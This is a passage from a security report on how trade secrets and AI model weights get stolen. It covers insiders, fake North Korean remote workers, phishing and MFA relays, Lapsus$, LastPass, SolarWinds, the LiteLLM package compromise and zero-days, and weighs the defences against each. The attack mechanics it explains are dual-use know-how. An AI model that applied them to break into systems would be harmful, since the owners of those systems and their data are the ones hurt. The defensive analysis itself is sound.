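Individual cases can't establish how common insiders are, so the usual evidence is two studies by the lawyer David Almeling and four co-authors. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (2010) examined nearly 400 cases from 1950 to 2008 in which a federal district court issued a written opinion. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in State Courts* (2011) covered 358 state appeal decisions from 1995 to 2009.

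| Who the owner accused | Federal, 1950–2007 | Federal, 2008 | State, 1995–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee or former employee | 52% | 59% | 77% |
| Business partner | 40% | 31% | 20% |

In each sample, about nine in ten cases or more involved someone the owner already knew. The studies counted lawsuits, and several things have to happen before a theft leads to one. The figure therefore doesn't prove that insiders commit nearly all thefts of trade secrets, though security companies like to quote it as proof.

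A victim can sue only someone it can identify. If an engineer leaves for a competitor that then launches a similar product, the victim has a suspect with a known address, a signed confidentiality agreement and a new employer who can pay damages. The victim may never learn that a hacker copied the same files through a rented server abroad, and if it does, it may have nobody to take to court. Even if investigators trace the theft to a foreign intelligence service, a lawsuit is unlikely to recover anything.

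This filter alone could produce the whole result. Suppose employees commit 50 thefts and foreign hackers commit another 50. If victims discover the theft and sue a named person in 40% of the employee cases but only 4% of the hacking cases, 20 employees and 2 hackers will be sued. Insiders would then be 91% of the defendants after committing half the thefts. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that the nine-in-ten figure from court cases cannot be read as insiders' share of all thefts.

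The business partner category covers customers, suppliers and licensees who received a secret under a contract and allegedly used it beyond the agreed purpose. Many of these disputes are about what the contract allowed and have little in common with an employee copying files. Only the employee row is close to the route discussed here, and even that row contains accusations, some of which the courts rejected.

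The studies are also old. Their samples end before most companies moved their documents to the cloud, and before the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave owners a general right to sue in federal court. Remote work has since made copying easier for insiders, while large-scale hacking has given outsiders more opportunities, so the old percentages aren't a reliable guide to current ones, which could be higher or lower.

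Criminal cases are similarly biased towards thieves who are easy to identify. Ding's case reached court because he put Google's name on his slides, and someone who saw or heard about the presentation alerted the company. If he had kept the files at home and quietly used what he learned from them, Google might still not know. Such undiscovered thefts are missing from the court data too, so those data can overstate insiders' *share* of thefts while understating their *number*.

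### Employees hired under false names

Ding and Levandowski were genuine employees who began stealing after Google hired them. A thief can also take a job in order to get access. Governments sometimes recruit people who already work for a target, but North Korea has had its own operatives apply for jobs there.

In this scheme, a North Korean programmer, often living in China or Russia, applies for a remote job under a stolen or borrowed identity, usually an American's. If he gets the job, the company posts a laptop to what it believes is his home. The address belongs to a paid accomplice, who keeps the laptop switched on and installs software that lets the programmer control it from abroad. A house full of these laptops is known as a laptop farm. To the employer, the new recruit appears to log in from an American address, on a company computer, with credentials it issued. He doesn't need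 a fake login page or a software flaw to get in, because he already deceived the company at the job interview.

Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran a laptop farm, helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies and bring in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison, far longer than Ding's sentence for stealing AI secrets. The security company CrowdStrike investigated more than 320 cases of such workers in the year to mid-2025, over three times as many as the year before. They also accounted for most of the insider cases that Mandiant counted in 2025. The CrowdStrike and Mandiant figures cover only known cases among their clients, and nobody knows how many workers remain undetected.

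Most of the North Korean workers seem to want the salary, which goes largely to their government, so a rise in Mandiant's insider figure need not mean that more insiders are stealing designs. But programmers need to read code to do their jobs, and some of these workers take it. The FBI warned in January 2025 that North Korean workers had copied companies' code repositories to personal accounts, and that some had threatened to publish stolen code unless the employer paid. In a case US prosecutors announced in June 2025, a conspirator abroad opened files containing export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

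These workers act for a state but may be no more skilled than their colleagues. Stricter identity checks, such as meeting a recruit in person before handing over a laptop, would stop many of them at little cost. Those checks would not have stopped Ding, who applied under his own name and worked at Google for three years before he uploaded his first file.

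## Phishing, phone deception and stolen credentials

An outsider who logs in as an employee can open whatever that employee can open, and the theft looks like ordinary work to most monitoring software. The thief needs a credential, which can be a password, a one-time code, or a token (a long string of characters that a browser or program presents instead of a password). Verizon reports credential abuse at some stage in 39% of the breaches it counts.

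### Where thieves get credentials

Many thieves get login details by asking employees for them. A caller who claims to be from the IT department sends an employee to a copy of the company's login page and talks him through signing in. Companies often use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app. But a fake page can relay the code to the real site before it expires, much as the Larkfield thief relayed the engineer's password. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortion group that combined phone calls with such relays to get into companies' cloud systems.

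The caller can also ring the help desk, pose as an employee who has lost a phone, and ask for a new password. According to Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), recent callers also register their own devices for MFA, so they can approve later logins without another call. If the company sends login codes by text message, a thief can try a SIM swap, which means tricking or bribing a phone company's staff into moving the employee's number to the thief's SIM card.

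Attackers can also use malware to steal credentials without talking to anyone. Programs called infostealers copy saved passwords and login tokens from infected computers, which may include personal ones that the employer doesn't manage. Criminals sell these credentials to each other, along with passwords leaked from websites. If an employee uses the same password for work and a shopping site, someone who hacks the site can use that password to get into the employer's systems.

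Attackers also find credentials in software. A programmer who wants one program to log in to another may write the key into the code, where anyone who obtains the code can read it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on criminals and spies who used the company's AI models, describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, turned them back into readable code and searched them for keys. A second operation collected stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Together the two operations supplied the first credential for most of the confirmed break-ins linked to that person.

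The first stolen credential often opens only one system, so the thief searches that system for more. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, describes intruders finding a spreadsheet of administrators' passwords, cloud access keys in the chat program Slack, and a powerful account's password inside a script on a badly configured shared drive. Employees had put these there to make their work easier, much as the Larkfield engineer's colleague pasted a server password into the company chat.

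### Lapsus$ and the source code of large companies

Lapsus$ was a loose group with eight to ten known members, based mainly in Britain and Brazil, and some of them were teenagers. It attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies between late 2021 and late 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board leaves most victims unnamed in its text, but its footnotes identify three with especially valuable technology:

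- **Microsoft** lost about 37 gigabytes of source code from more than 250 projects, which Lapsus$ published.
- **Samsung** lost 190 gigabytes of source code, which also ended up online.
- **Nvidia**, the chipmaker, lost proprietary information and two certificates for signing software. The thieves claimed to have a terabyte of its data and released about 150 gigabytes.

Researchers saw no zero-days in the attacks the Board studied. The intruders impersonated employees to help desks and bought credentials from criminal brokers. Some sent an employee repeated login prompts, at times late at night, until the employee approved one. Lapsus$ also advertised for insiders and offered up to $20,000 a week for phone company access that it could use to carry out SIM swaps.

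The Cyber Safety Review Board studied several overlapping groups together and didn't try to determine who carried out each attack, so its list of methods covers all the groups and doesn't show which were used against Nvidia or Samsung. One security company told the board that 40–60% of Lapsus$ break-ins involved exploiting well-known flaws in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts. Better patching might therefore have contained some intrusions that began with a phone call.

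The thieves seem to have earned little from the code. They threatened to release Nvidia's data unless the company removed a limit on using its graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. When that failed, they offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million. The FBI found no evidence that Lapsus$ had sold stolen data or that any victim had paid, although other experts told the Board that some victims had.

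Lapsus$ is unusually well documented because it boasted about its attacks. It announced thefts on the messaging app Telegram, polled its followers on whom to attack next, and joined the online channels where victims were discussing their response. In at least one case it announced that it was inside a company while it was still copying data, and the company cut it off. Such attacks are most worrying because they are cheap. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that a low-skilled attacker could start with a few thousand dollars and succeed against well-defended organisations. That sum is within RAND's $10,000 limit for OC2.

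### LastPass and the engineer's home computer

LastPass sells a password manager, which keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault. The customer's master password unlocks the vault and never reaches LastPass, so the company can't read what it stores. In 2022 it kept backup copies of the vaults in Amazon's cloud storage. ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), the UK data-protection regulator's account of the breach, explains that a thief needed three keys to copy this backup:

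1. An access key for the Amazon storage.
2. An encryption key for the backup, which LastPass kept in its source code repository, itself encrypted.
3. A decryption key to unlock the second key. Four senior employees held it in their own work vaults.

This was a sensible design, and it failed because one of those four people could get at everything the thief still lacked.

The intruder first compromised a software developer's company laptop. LastPass never established how, because the intruder hid the traces and an operating system upgrade happened at the same time. The developer had logged in with MFA, and the intruder used that login to copy 14 of about 200 source code repositories, which contained the second key in encrypted form. An alarm went off on 11 August, when the intruder tried to run commands that the developer's account had no permission to use.

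A day later an intruder got into the home computer of one of the four key holders through a known security flaw in the engineer's version of Plex, a program for streaming films and music. The intruder installed a keylogger, which records everything typed on a computer, and captured the engineer's master password. The break-in exposed LastPass because the company let staff open their work vaults on personal computers and link them to their private vaults, so that one master password opened both. The intruder got past MFA with a stolen cookie, a small piece of data that marked the engineer's computer as one LastPass already trusted.

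LastPass replaced its storage access keys between 16 and 18 August. On 20 August the intruder exported the engineer's work vault, which presumably contained the new keys, and went on copying the backup until 22 September. Amazon's monitoring raised an alarm on 15 October, but the message went to a mailing list where all but one of the recipients worked for GoTo, the business that LastPass was separating from. LastPass's security team heard about the alarm 18 days later.

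The thief took personal data on 1.6 million UK customers, along with the encrypted vaults, and the ICO fined LastPass £1.2 million. The ICO had no evidence showing whether the same intruder carried out both intrusions, so the case is useful for studying how the data was stolen but not what type of attacker stole it. The case would also be hard to classify, because Verizon might count the breach of the home computer as exploitation of a software flaw, even though the intruder used the flaw to get a password.

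It is less clear whether anyone has read the vaults. The ICO saw no evidence of it, but TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* reports that researchers have since linked a string of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach. These accounts could both be right, because someone with a copy of a vault can guess master passwords on their own computers for years, with no login page to lock them out or record the attempts.

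The time needed to guess a master password depends on the number of possible passwords and the computation each guess requires. In 2022 LastPass by default ran a master password through 100,100 rounds of a scrambling calculation to produce the vault's key, and a guesser has to do the same for every attempt. The default is now 600,000 rounds, so each guess takes about six times as much computation. One extra random character in the master password, drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits, would make the search 36 times as long. Neither change protects a vault that a thief has already copied, so its owner has to replace the passwords inside it.

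LastPass's competitor 1Password was breached in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *1Password Hacked, Customer Data and Source Code Stolen in GitHub Account Breach* (2026), an intruder used an employee's GitHub account to copy private source code and to plant malicious code in the company's servers, which gave access to customers' names and e-mail addresses. 1Password says that nobody reached the vaults or their keys, and it has cancelled the stolen token and replaced its internal credentials. That is reassuring, but so was LastPass's first assessment of its own breach. The source code stolen from LastPass became far more damaging once the thief had the key to decrypt one line of it.

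### From one token to a whole cloud in three hours

The LastPass theft took weeks, but recent intruders have been much faster. Anthropic found its Claude models being used in attacks by people it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. Most of these attackers' intrusions began with compromised credentials. In one, the attacker used a single stolen developer token to gain full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

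Anthropic reports that the affiliates typically used one stolen credential to get many more. They copied the secrets stored across a group of servers, turned administrators' tokens into more powerful ones, and inserted commands into the automated systems that build and release software. They also took tables of active logins from databases. They then created their own keys in the victim's accounts so they could keep their access after the victim cancelled the stolen credential. At a software provider, one affiliate took about 34 hours to collect more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

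LastPass started replacing its access keys five days after its first alarm. An intruder who needs three hours would finish long before that, and even a security team that met the next morning would be too late.

We can't tell from these cases how common the route is. Anthropic sees only attackers who use its models, and it picked its examples because they were notable, so three hours is probably quick even by current standards. The affiliates mostly wanted customer databases to use for extortion, but a token that gives control of a whole cloud environment will normally also give access to whatever else the company keeps there.

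Governments use stolen logins as well. Anthropic links one operation to Russian espionage against Ukraine and its supporters. The operation mainly used device code phishing, which relies on the real login page. Some devices, such as televisions, are awkward to type on, so a service lets the owner log them in by entering a short code on another device. The spy requests a code and persuades the victim to enter it, and the service then logs the spy's machine in to the victim's account. The operation took mail from at least eight organisations this way. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, although Anthropic doesn't say how.

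Arrests have not stopped the phone calls. Arghire (2026), in *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward*, reported the arrest of a suspected ShinyHunters leader in September. Two months later, the login company Okta found that callers whose stolen data used to appear on the ShinyHunters site were now publishing under the name INCEPTION, according to The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026). Somebody has also announced the return of ShinyHunters itself, but Ofonagoro (2026), in *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site*, describes the claim as unverified. The INCEPTION callers now favour web addresses that combine the target's name with the word "legal". They often register an address on the day a campaign starts or the day before, which leaves little time to add it to a list of known fakes.

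### Which defence stops which step

Forms of MFA differ greatly in which attacks they stop. In the table, "fails" means the thief can still get in.

| Second proof of identity | SIM swap | Fake page that relays the login | Repeated prompts | Help-desk reset | Token copied after login |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | Fails | Fails | Does not apply | Fails | Fails |
| Code from an app | Holds | Fails | Does not apply | Fails | Fails |
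| Prompt to approve in an app | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Prompt that asks for a number shown on the login screen | Holds | Fails | Mostly holds | Fails | Fails |
| Hardware security key or passkey | Holds | Holds | Does not apply | Fails | Fails |

A **hardware security key** is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When an employee registers it with a website, the device creates a pair of matching numbers, keeps the secret one and gives the site the other. At each login, the site sends a new random number. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to, the device signs both with its secret number, and the site checks the signature.

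This defeats the relay because the address is part of what the device signs. If the employee is on a fake page, the browser reports the fake page's address, and the real site rejects the result. There is also no code that a caller could ask the employee to read out. A passkey works in the same way but keeps the secret number on a phone or computer. The Cyber Safety Review Board found hardware-backed logins the most resilient against the groups it studied, and the phishing kit that Okta examined in 2026 is not designed to get past passkeys. The protection is lost if the company still lets anyone who claims to have lost their key log in by text message, because a thief can make the same claim. Keys and passkeys also don't stop device code phishing, since the victim is on the genuine page. A company can switch off device code login for staff who don't need it.

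The last column of the table matters most for anyone guarding a valuable asset. After a user logs in, the site gives the browser a session token so the user doesn't have to log in again for every click. A thief who copies the token with malware can use the account for the rest of the session, however strong the login was. The trusted-device cookie at LastPass helped the thief for much the same reason.

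**Short-lived tokens** limit the damage. Some Lapsus$ victims shortened their sessions, and a token that expires after an hour is little use to a criminal who buys it the next day. Short-lived tokens help less against a fast intruder. An eight-hour token would have outlasted the three-hour takeover that Anthropic describes, and even a one-hour token might have given the thief time to create new keys without that time limit. Malware that stays on the computer can also keep collecting fresh tokens. In another case in the same report, criminals distributed a fake AI tool that collected new ones whenever the victim's old credentials stopped working.

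**Device checks** allow logins only from computers that the company manages. They would have kept the LastPass engineer's work vault off the home computer, and LastPass finished giving all its staff company-owned devices at the end of 2024. A company can also tie each token to one machine, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. One Lapsus$ victim started looking for Slack sessions that reappeared on unfamiliar machines, which catches some thieves after they get in. But device checks don't stop an intruder who works from inside an approved device, and the first LastPass intrusion happened on a company laptop. Thieves also try to get their own devices approved, as the phone scammers Mandiant described and the Russian operation did, so registering a new device needs at least as much proof as logging in.

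**Help-desk verification** closes the easiest way around the other measures. The intruders in the Cyber Safety Review Board's study had collected answers to employees' security questions before they called, so a correct answer was weak evidence of who was calling. One victim now requires a video call before it resets anyone's MFA. This makes it harder for a stranger to impersonate an employee, but a convincing live forgery might still fool a help-desk worker, and a bribed worker can skip the call. The measure also doesn't protect an employee who believes a caller posing as the help desk.

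These four measures all apply to people logging in, but many of the most powerful credentials belong to programs. A hardware key would have stopped the fake payroll page at Larkfield but would not have protected the password for the server's automatic jobs, because nobody is there to touch a key when a program logs in. Larkfield could delete that password and have its cloud provider issue each job a token that lasts a few minutes and opens only the folders the job needs. Staff would then have no lasting password to paste into a chat or leave in source code, though anyone who could run their own code inside the job would still receive the token.

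## Suppliers, contractors and software packages

Every company runs code it didn't write, and most let outside firms store some of their data or log in to their systems. A thief who can't get into the company may be able to get into one of those firms instead. Verizon's 48% figure for third-party involvement covers far more than such cases. Supply-chain compromise in a narrower sense takes three forms: a thief can tamper with a product before its maker ships it, plant malicious code in a free software package, or steal from a service provider that holds the victim's data or access tokens. A contractor with a login to the victim's systems counts as a service provider, but contractor staff who steal count as insiders.

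### A tampered update: SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor and manage their networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, dates the break-in at SolarWinds to as early as January 2019 and attributes it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three likely ways in (a zero-day vulnerability in another firm's product, a guessed password, or phishing), but the company couldn't tell which one the hackers used.

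The intruders tampered with SolarWinds' build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished program, rather than the stored source code. After a test run in October 2019, they inserted a back door into the versions of Orion released between March and June 2020. SolarWinds signed and distributed these versions as usual. Customers trusted the signature, and those who promptly installed the updates gave the intruders access to a server that helps run the whole network.

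Roughly 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version, and news reports often give that figure as the number of victims. SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had used it to hack fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers with no internet access, where the back door couldn't contact its operators. The intruders ignored most of the rest. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) gives a similar total of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, many of them technology firms, which is about 0.6% of the organisations exposed.

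Microsoft was among the victims, but the intruders took only a small part of its source code. They first opened a source code file in late November 2020, and Microsoft noticed unusual activity in December and secured the accounts they were using. Microsoft (2021) reports that in nearly all the repositories they reached, they viewed only a few files, which they had found by searching. From a small number they also downloaded code, including parts of the Exchange e-mail server and the Azure cloud service. The Azure code included security and identity components, which a spy could study for flaws. The intruders' search terms suggest that they were mainly looking for passwords and keys, and Microsoft says the code contained none that worked.

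The security company FireEye detected an intrusion in its own systems in November 2020 and later alerted SolarWinds. By then the back door had been circulating for about eight months.

### A malicious package: LiteLLM

A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public collection. LiteLLM is a popular free package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. It is in PyPI, the main collection for Python.

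The attack on LiteLLM began with another supplier's product, a free security scanner called Trivy that LiteLLM ran while building its software. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking the file. Attackers had released a malicious version, which exposed a LiteLLM access token, according to the security advisory that Openwall (2026) reproduces. On 24 March 2026 the attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the company's release process.

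LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that PyPI quarantined both malicious versions after about 40 minutes. Until then, anyone who installed the latest version also got a program that searched their machine for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. The victims trusted that a new version of a well-known package came from its usual developers.

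The number of organisations that installed those versions is uncertain. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month, or about 88,000 in an average 40 minutes. Some of those would have been for older, safe versions. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, puts the totals at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines (automated processes that build and test programs). The pipeline figure is about five times the estimated number of downloads. Either many pipelines shared a download, or the count includes pipelines that never installed a malicious version.

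LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks. On 21 October the new process "built, signed and published" another malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026), which also stole credentials.

### A service provider: Salesloft Drift

Drift, Salesloft's sales tool, held a token for each customer's Salesforce database that it could access. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that such tokens work without a password or an MFA check. Customers trusted Salesloft to keep the tokens safe, and anyone who stole them could read whatever Drift could read.

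From 8 to 18 August 2025, thieves used the stolen tokens to export large amounts of data. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the thieves searched customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. They judge that the thieves mainly wanted credentials, because the thieves searched the copied data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

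| Case | What the victims trusted | What the attacker gained | Organisations exposed | Organisations hacked or robbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A signed update from a known maker | A back door on a network management server | Up to 18,000 | About 100 companies and nine US agencies |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | The newest version of a popular package | Credentials on the machines that installed it | Over 2,500, by an AI-generated summary | No reliable count |
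| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | A provider with standing access to their data | Customer records and any credentials in them | Over 700 | Hundreds, with no exact count |

### Why one break-in reaches so many victims

An attacker who pays for one break-in at a supplier can then choose targets among all its customers. If the SolarWinds operation cost $10 million, RAND's ceiling for a standard operation by a leading cyber power, that would be a little over $90,000 for each of the about 100 companies and nine government agencies hacked. The real cost is unknown, but breaking into them one at a time would surely have cost far more.

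Malicious packages can spread by themselves. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud got into npm, the largest collection of JavaScript packages. It stole a developer's credentials, logged in to npm as that developer, and added itself to other packages. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports more than 500 infected packages. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, the worm allegedly compromised the account that the security company CrowdStrike uses to publish packages.

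Shai-Hulud also posted the stolen credentials publicly, where other thieves could take them. A second wave that November exposed about 400,000 secrets, and over 60% of the stolen npm tokens still worked in early December, according to the security company Wiz, cited in Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025).

Criminals can also steal data from many customers by breaching a single service provider. Anthropic describes one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, an attacker exploited a flaw at a software vendor and took data from thousands of its customers.

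A single customer can do little to prevent this, because the break-in happens on someone else's machines. Intruders were in SolarWinds' systems for almost two years without the company knowing, so a customer who asked whether those systems were secure could have received an honest but wrong answer. Some victims don't know they use the supplier's software. LiteLLM's developers warned that other packages, such as tools for building AI agents, might have installed LiteLLM automatically. A programmer could therefore have lost credentials to a package they never chose, because its maker had run a compromised scanner.

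Customers can still limit what a compromised supplier can reach. Organisations that ran Orion on servers without internet access installed the back door too, but the intruders couldn't use it.

### Prized assets or customer records

Anthropic also reports that the Russian operation behind the device code phishing compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The spies used this access to send malware to guests' phones and computers, and were especially interested in Ukrainian officials and drone makers. With that operation, the cases above come to eight attacks, counting both waves of Shai-Hulud as one:

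| What the attackers took or tried to take | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Credentials | 3 (Shai-Hulud and both LiteLLM attacks) |
| Data that providers held for their customers | 3 (Drift and the two software providers in Anthropic's report) |
| Data from hotel guests and their devices | 1 |
| Source code, e-mail and internal files | 1 (SolarWinds) |

Only the SolarWinds attackers are known to have taken source code from a supplier's customers. Besides taking code from Microsoft, they downloaded some source code from the e-mail security company Mimecast and accessed digital certificates it had issued, Security Magazine (2021) reports. According to The Record, they also stole gigabytes of data from the IT company Unisys and accessed e-mails and 145 other files at the communications company Avaya. So at least two of these four companies lost source code. In 2025, thieves also used a supplier to steal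 cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit.

Eight well-publicised attacks aren't a random sample, so one in eight is not a base rate. The results seem to depend more on what the attackers wanted than on what they could reach this way. The Russian service had access to thousands of networks and chose a small number to spy on. Criminals who extort companies have more use for customer records, which are easy to find and embarrassing to lose.

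The count can also miss later thefts made with stolen credentials. A cloud key from a programmer's laptop isn't itself a valuable asset, but it may give access to the storage where one is kept. If a thief took Larkfield's weights with a key that a malicious package had stolen months earlier, investigators might record the cause only as a stolen credential. Packages could therefore lead to more thefts of valuable assets than the record shows. AI developers also share material with firms that label training data or evaluate models, and a thief who steals it from one of those firms may not need the developer's keys.

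### Defences and their limits

**Signed builds** show that a file came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. They can expose a file that a thief uploads with a stolen publishing token, as in the March attack on LiteLLM, if users check the signature and the thief doesn't also have the signing key. They don't help if the thief gets into the build system, because the maker then signs the malicious version. This happened to SolarWinds in 2020 and to LiteLLM in October 2026.

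The maker can check the build as well. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with different credentials and compares the results, so an intruder would have to tamper with all three in the same way. Microsoft verifies that the source files its compiler used match the originals, which should catch a file swapped during the build. Neither check catches malicious code already in the original source, since every copy would match. Customers can rarely run these checks, so they have to trust the maker to do so.

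**Pinned versions** stop a program from installing whatever is newest. The programmer names an exact version, preferably with a digital fingerprint of the file, and the computer installs only that. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) in March. LiteLLM might have avoided the attack if it had pinned Trivy.

Pinning also blocks security fixes until somebody changes the pin, and companies are already slow to fix known flaws. A compromise is to wait a few days before installing a new version, unless it fixes an urgent flaw. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the March packages, which were on PyPI for 40 minutes, but not the SolarWinds update, which went undetected for months.

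**Narrow token permissions** limit what a thief can take from a provider's customers. The Drift thieves also stole tokens for reading e-mail in Google Workspace, but these worked only for accounts that someone had connected to Drift. Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves got into very few accounts this way and could not have reached any others at the same companies.

But a sales tool has to read sales records to be useful, so a thief who has its token can read them too. Customers can reduce the damage by keeping passwords and keys out of support tickets. Where the system allows it, they could also accept a provider's token only from the provider's own servers. The Drift thieves connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, so this rule would probably have blocked them.

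**Vendor review** means asking suppliers about their security, or testing it, before buying from them. Many organisations don't do this thoroughly. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) says that none of the 23 federal agencies GAO had reviewed had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supply-chain risk. When a review finds problems, the supplier still has to fix them. Help Net Security, citing Verizon's data, reports that only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed the gaps in their multi-factor authentication. Fixing half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions found took almost eight months.

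A review is more useful if it leads a company to drop a supplier it doesn't need. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including one from the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM connects its users to Mistral's models, so it could have been compromised again. According to its *Security Update* (2026) on that attack, LiteLLM was unaffected because its programmers had written their own connection to Mistral and never installed the package.

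## Software flaws and state espionage

A programming mistake in software that the victim runs, like the flaw in Larkfield's remote-access program, may let thieves in even if they never deceive an employee or break into a supplier. In Verizon's 2026 report, 31% of the breaches began with such a flaw, but that figure covers attacks by both criminals who target thousands of companies at once and spies who want one company's designs.

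### Known flaws and zero-days

A flaw's value to a thief depends on who else knows about it. A zero-day, a flaw for which no patch exists yet, exposes even careful customers. Once the maker issues a patch, the zero-day becomes a known flaw, and only customers who haven't installed the patch are still at risk.

Criminals mostly use known flaws because somebody else has already found them. Attackers can also work out from a patch roughly where the mistake was, then search the internet for machines that still have it. Anthropic describes opportunists who race to exploit newly patched flaws this way, without choosing their victims in advance. Many companies are slow to patch. Verizon found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws attackers are known to use, though they had partly dealt with another 58%, according to the trade publication CPO Magazine, and had done nothing about the remaining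 16%.

An attacker has to find or buy a zero-day, and every use risks revealing it to the maker, so a cautious owner saves it for a target that justifies the risk. This favours states, but criminals can also justify the expense if they steal from many companies before the patch arrives. In August 2025 an extortion group broke into companies through what was probably a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations. The group began demanding money in September. Mandiant found malware from that campaign more often than any other kind in its 2025 investigations.

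Spies also use known flaws. Google's researchers tracked at least four groups that probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, another widely used business program, before SAP patched it in April 2025. After the patch, six more groups began using it, including several suspected of spying for China. A victim could not have identified the attacker from whether the flaw was a zero-day or already known.

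Mandiant estimates that, on average, attackers now begin to exploit a flaw seven days before its patch comes out. The figure covers only flaws that attackers use, and a few zero-days that stay secret for months can make the average much earlier. Patching still helps, as the six late arrivals at SAP show, but a company that installed every patch within an hour would remain vulnerable to some attackers.

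### Why thieves favour network appliances

A network appliance is a ready-made device that controls traffic, such as a firewall, a router or the gateway staff use to connect from home. Google's researchers counted 75 zero-days exploited worldwide in 2024, 20 of them in security and networking products.

These devices are easy to reach because they are exposed to the internet. A firewall sits between the internet and a company's file servers, and a gateway for remote staff has to accept connections from outside. The attacker often doesn't need an employee to click on anything.

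Appliances are also hard to monitor. Companies run detection software on their laptops and servers, but most appliances can't run it. Appliances also have little storage, so they keep few records for investigators to examine. The long BRICKSTORM intrusions depended on these limitations. Some of the malware Mandiant found on appliances survived reboots and standard clean-up.

An appliance can be valuable in itself because other people's data passes through it. Mandiant describes spies who copied passwords and sensitive data from that traffic, so they did not need to break into the computers behind the appliance.

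Mandiant advises companies to send the appliances' logs to a separate server and keep them for much longer than the usual 90 days. This gives a company a chance of learning how an intruder got in, though it won't keep intruders out. Larkfield could also require a separate login for the folder that holds its weights, so that taking over the gateway would not be enough to open the folder.

### How spies get in, by the numbers

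Spies seem to rely on software flaws far more than other attackers do. In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, espionage was a motive in 17% of breaches. Of those, 70% began with the exploitation of a flaw, compared with 20% of all breaches.

The gap is even wider than it looks, because the 20% includes espionage breaches. Those account for roughly 12 of the 20 percentage points (70% of 17%). The other 8 points come from the remaining 83% of breaches, so only about one in ten of those began with a flaw. This is a rough estimate, since Verizon doesn't calculate all its percentages from exactly the same set of breaches.

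The same arithmetic suggests that criminals have since caught up somewhat. In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with a flaw, while CPO Magazine reports that state-backed groups were involved in 15%. Even if all the state-backed breaches began with a flaw, other attackers would still account for 16 of the 31 points. That would be about 19% of the breaches without state backing, nearly double the earlier estimate. Changes in Verizon's contributors could explain part of the increase.

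The 70% figure has a serious gap, however, because Verizon's initial-access figures exclude insider misuse. An engineer recruited by a foreign government would not be counted. Mass campaigns can also inflate the 70% figure, as they do the figure for all breaches. It is still good evidence that spies favour software flaws when they hack, but it doesn't show how often they hack instead of recruiting someone.

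In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median dwell time (the time from the first evidence of an intruder to discovery) was 122 days for espionage and 14 days for all cases. The true median for espionage is probably higher, because the calculation can't include spies whom nobody has found.

In four months, a thief could copy even very large files in small pieces. If Larkfield's weights filled two terabytes, the thief would need to move only about 16 gigabytes, the size of a few films, on each of 122 nights.

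### Operation Aurora

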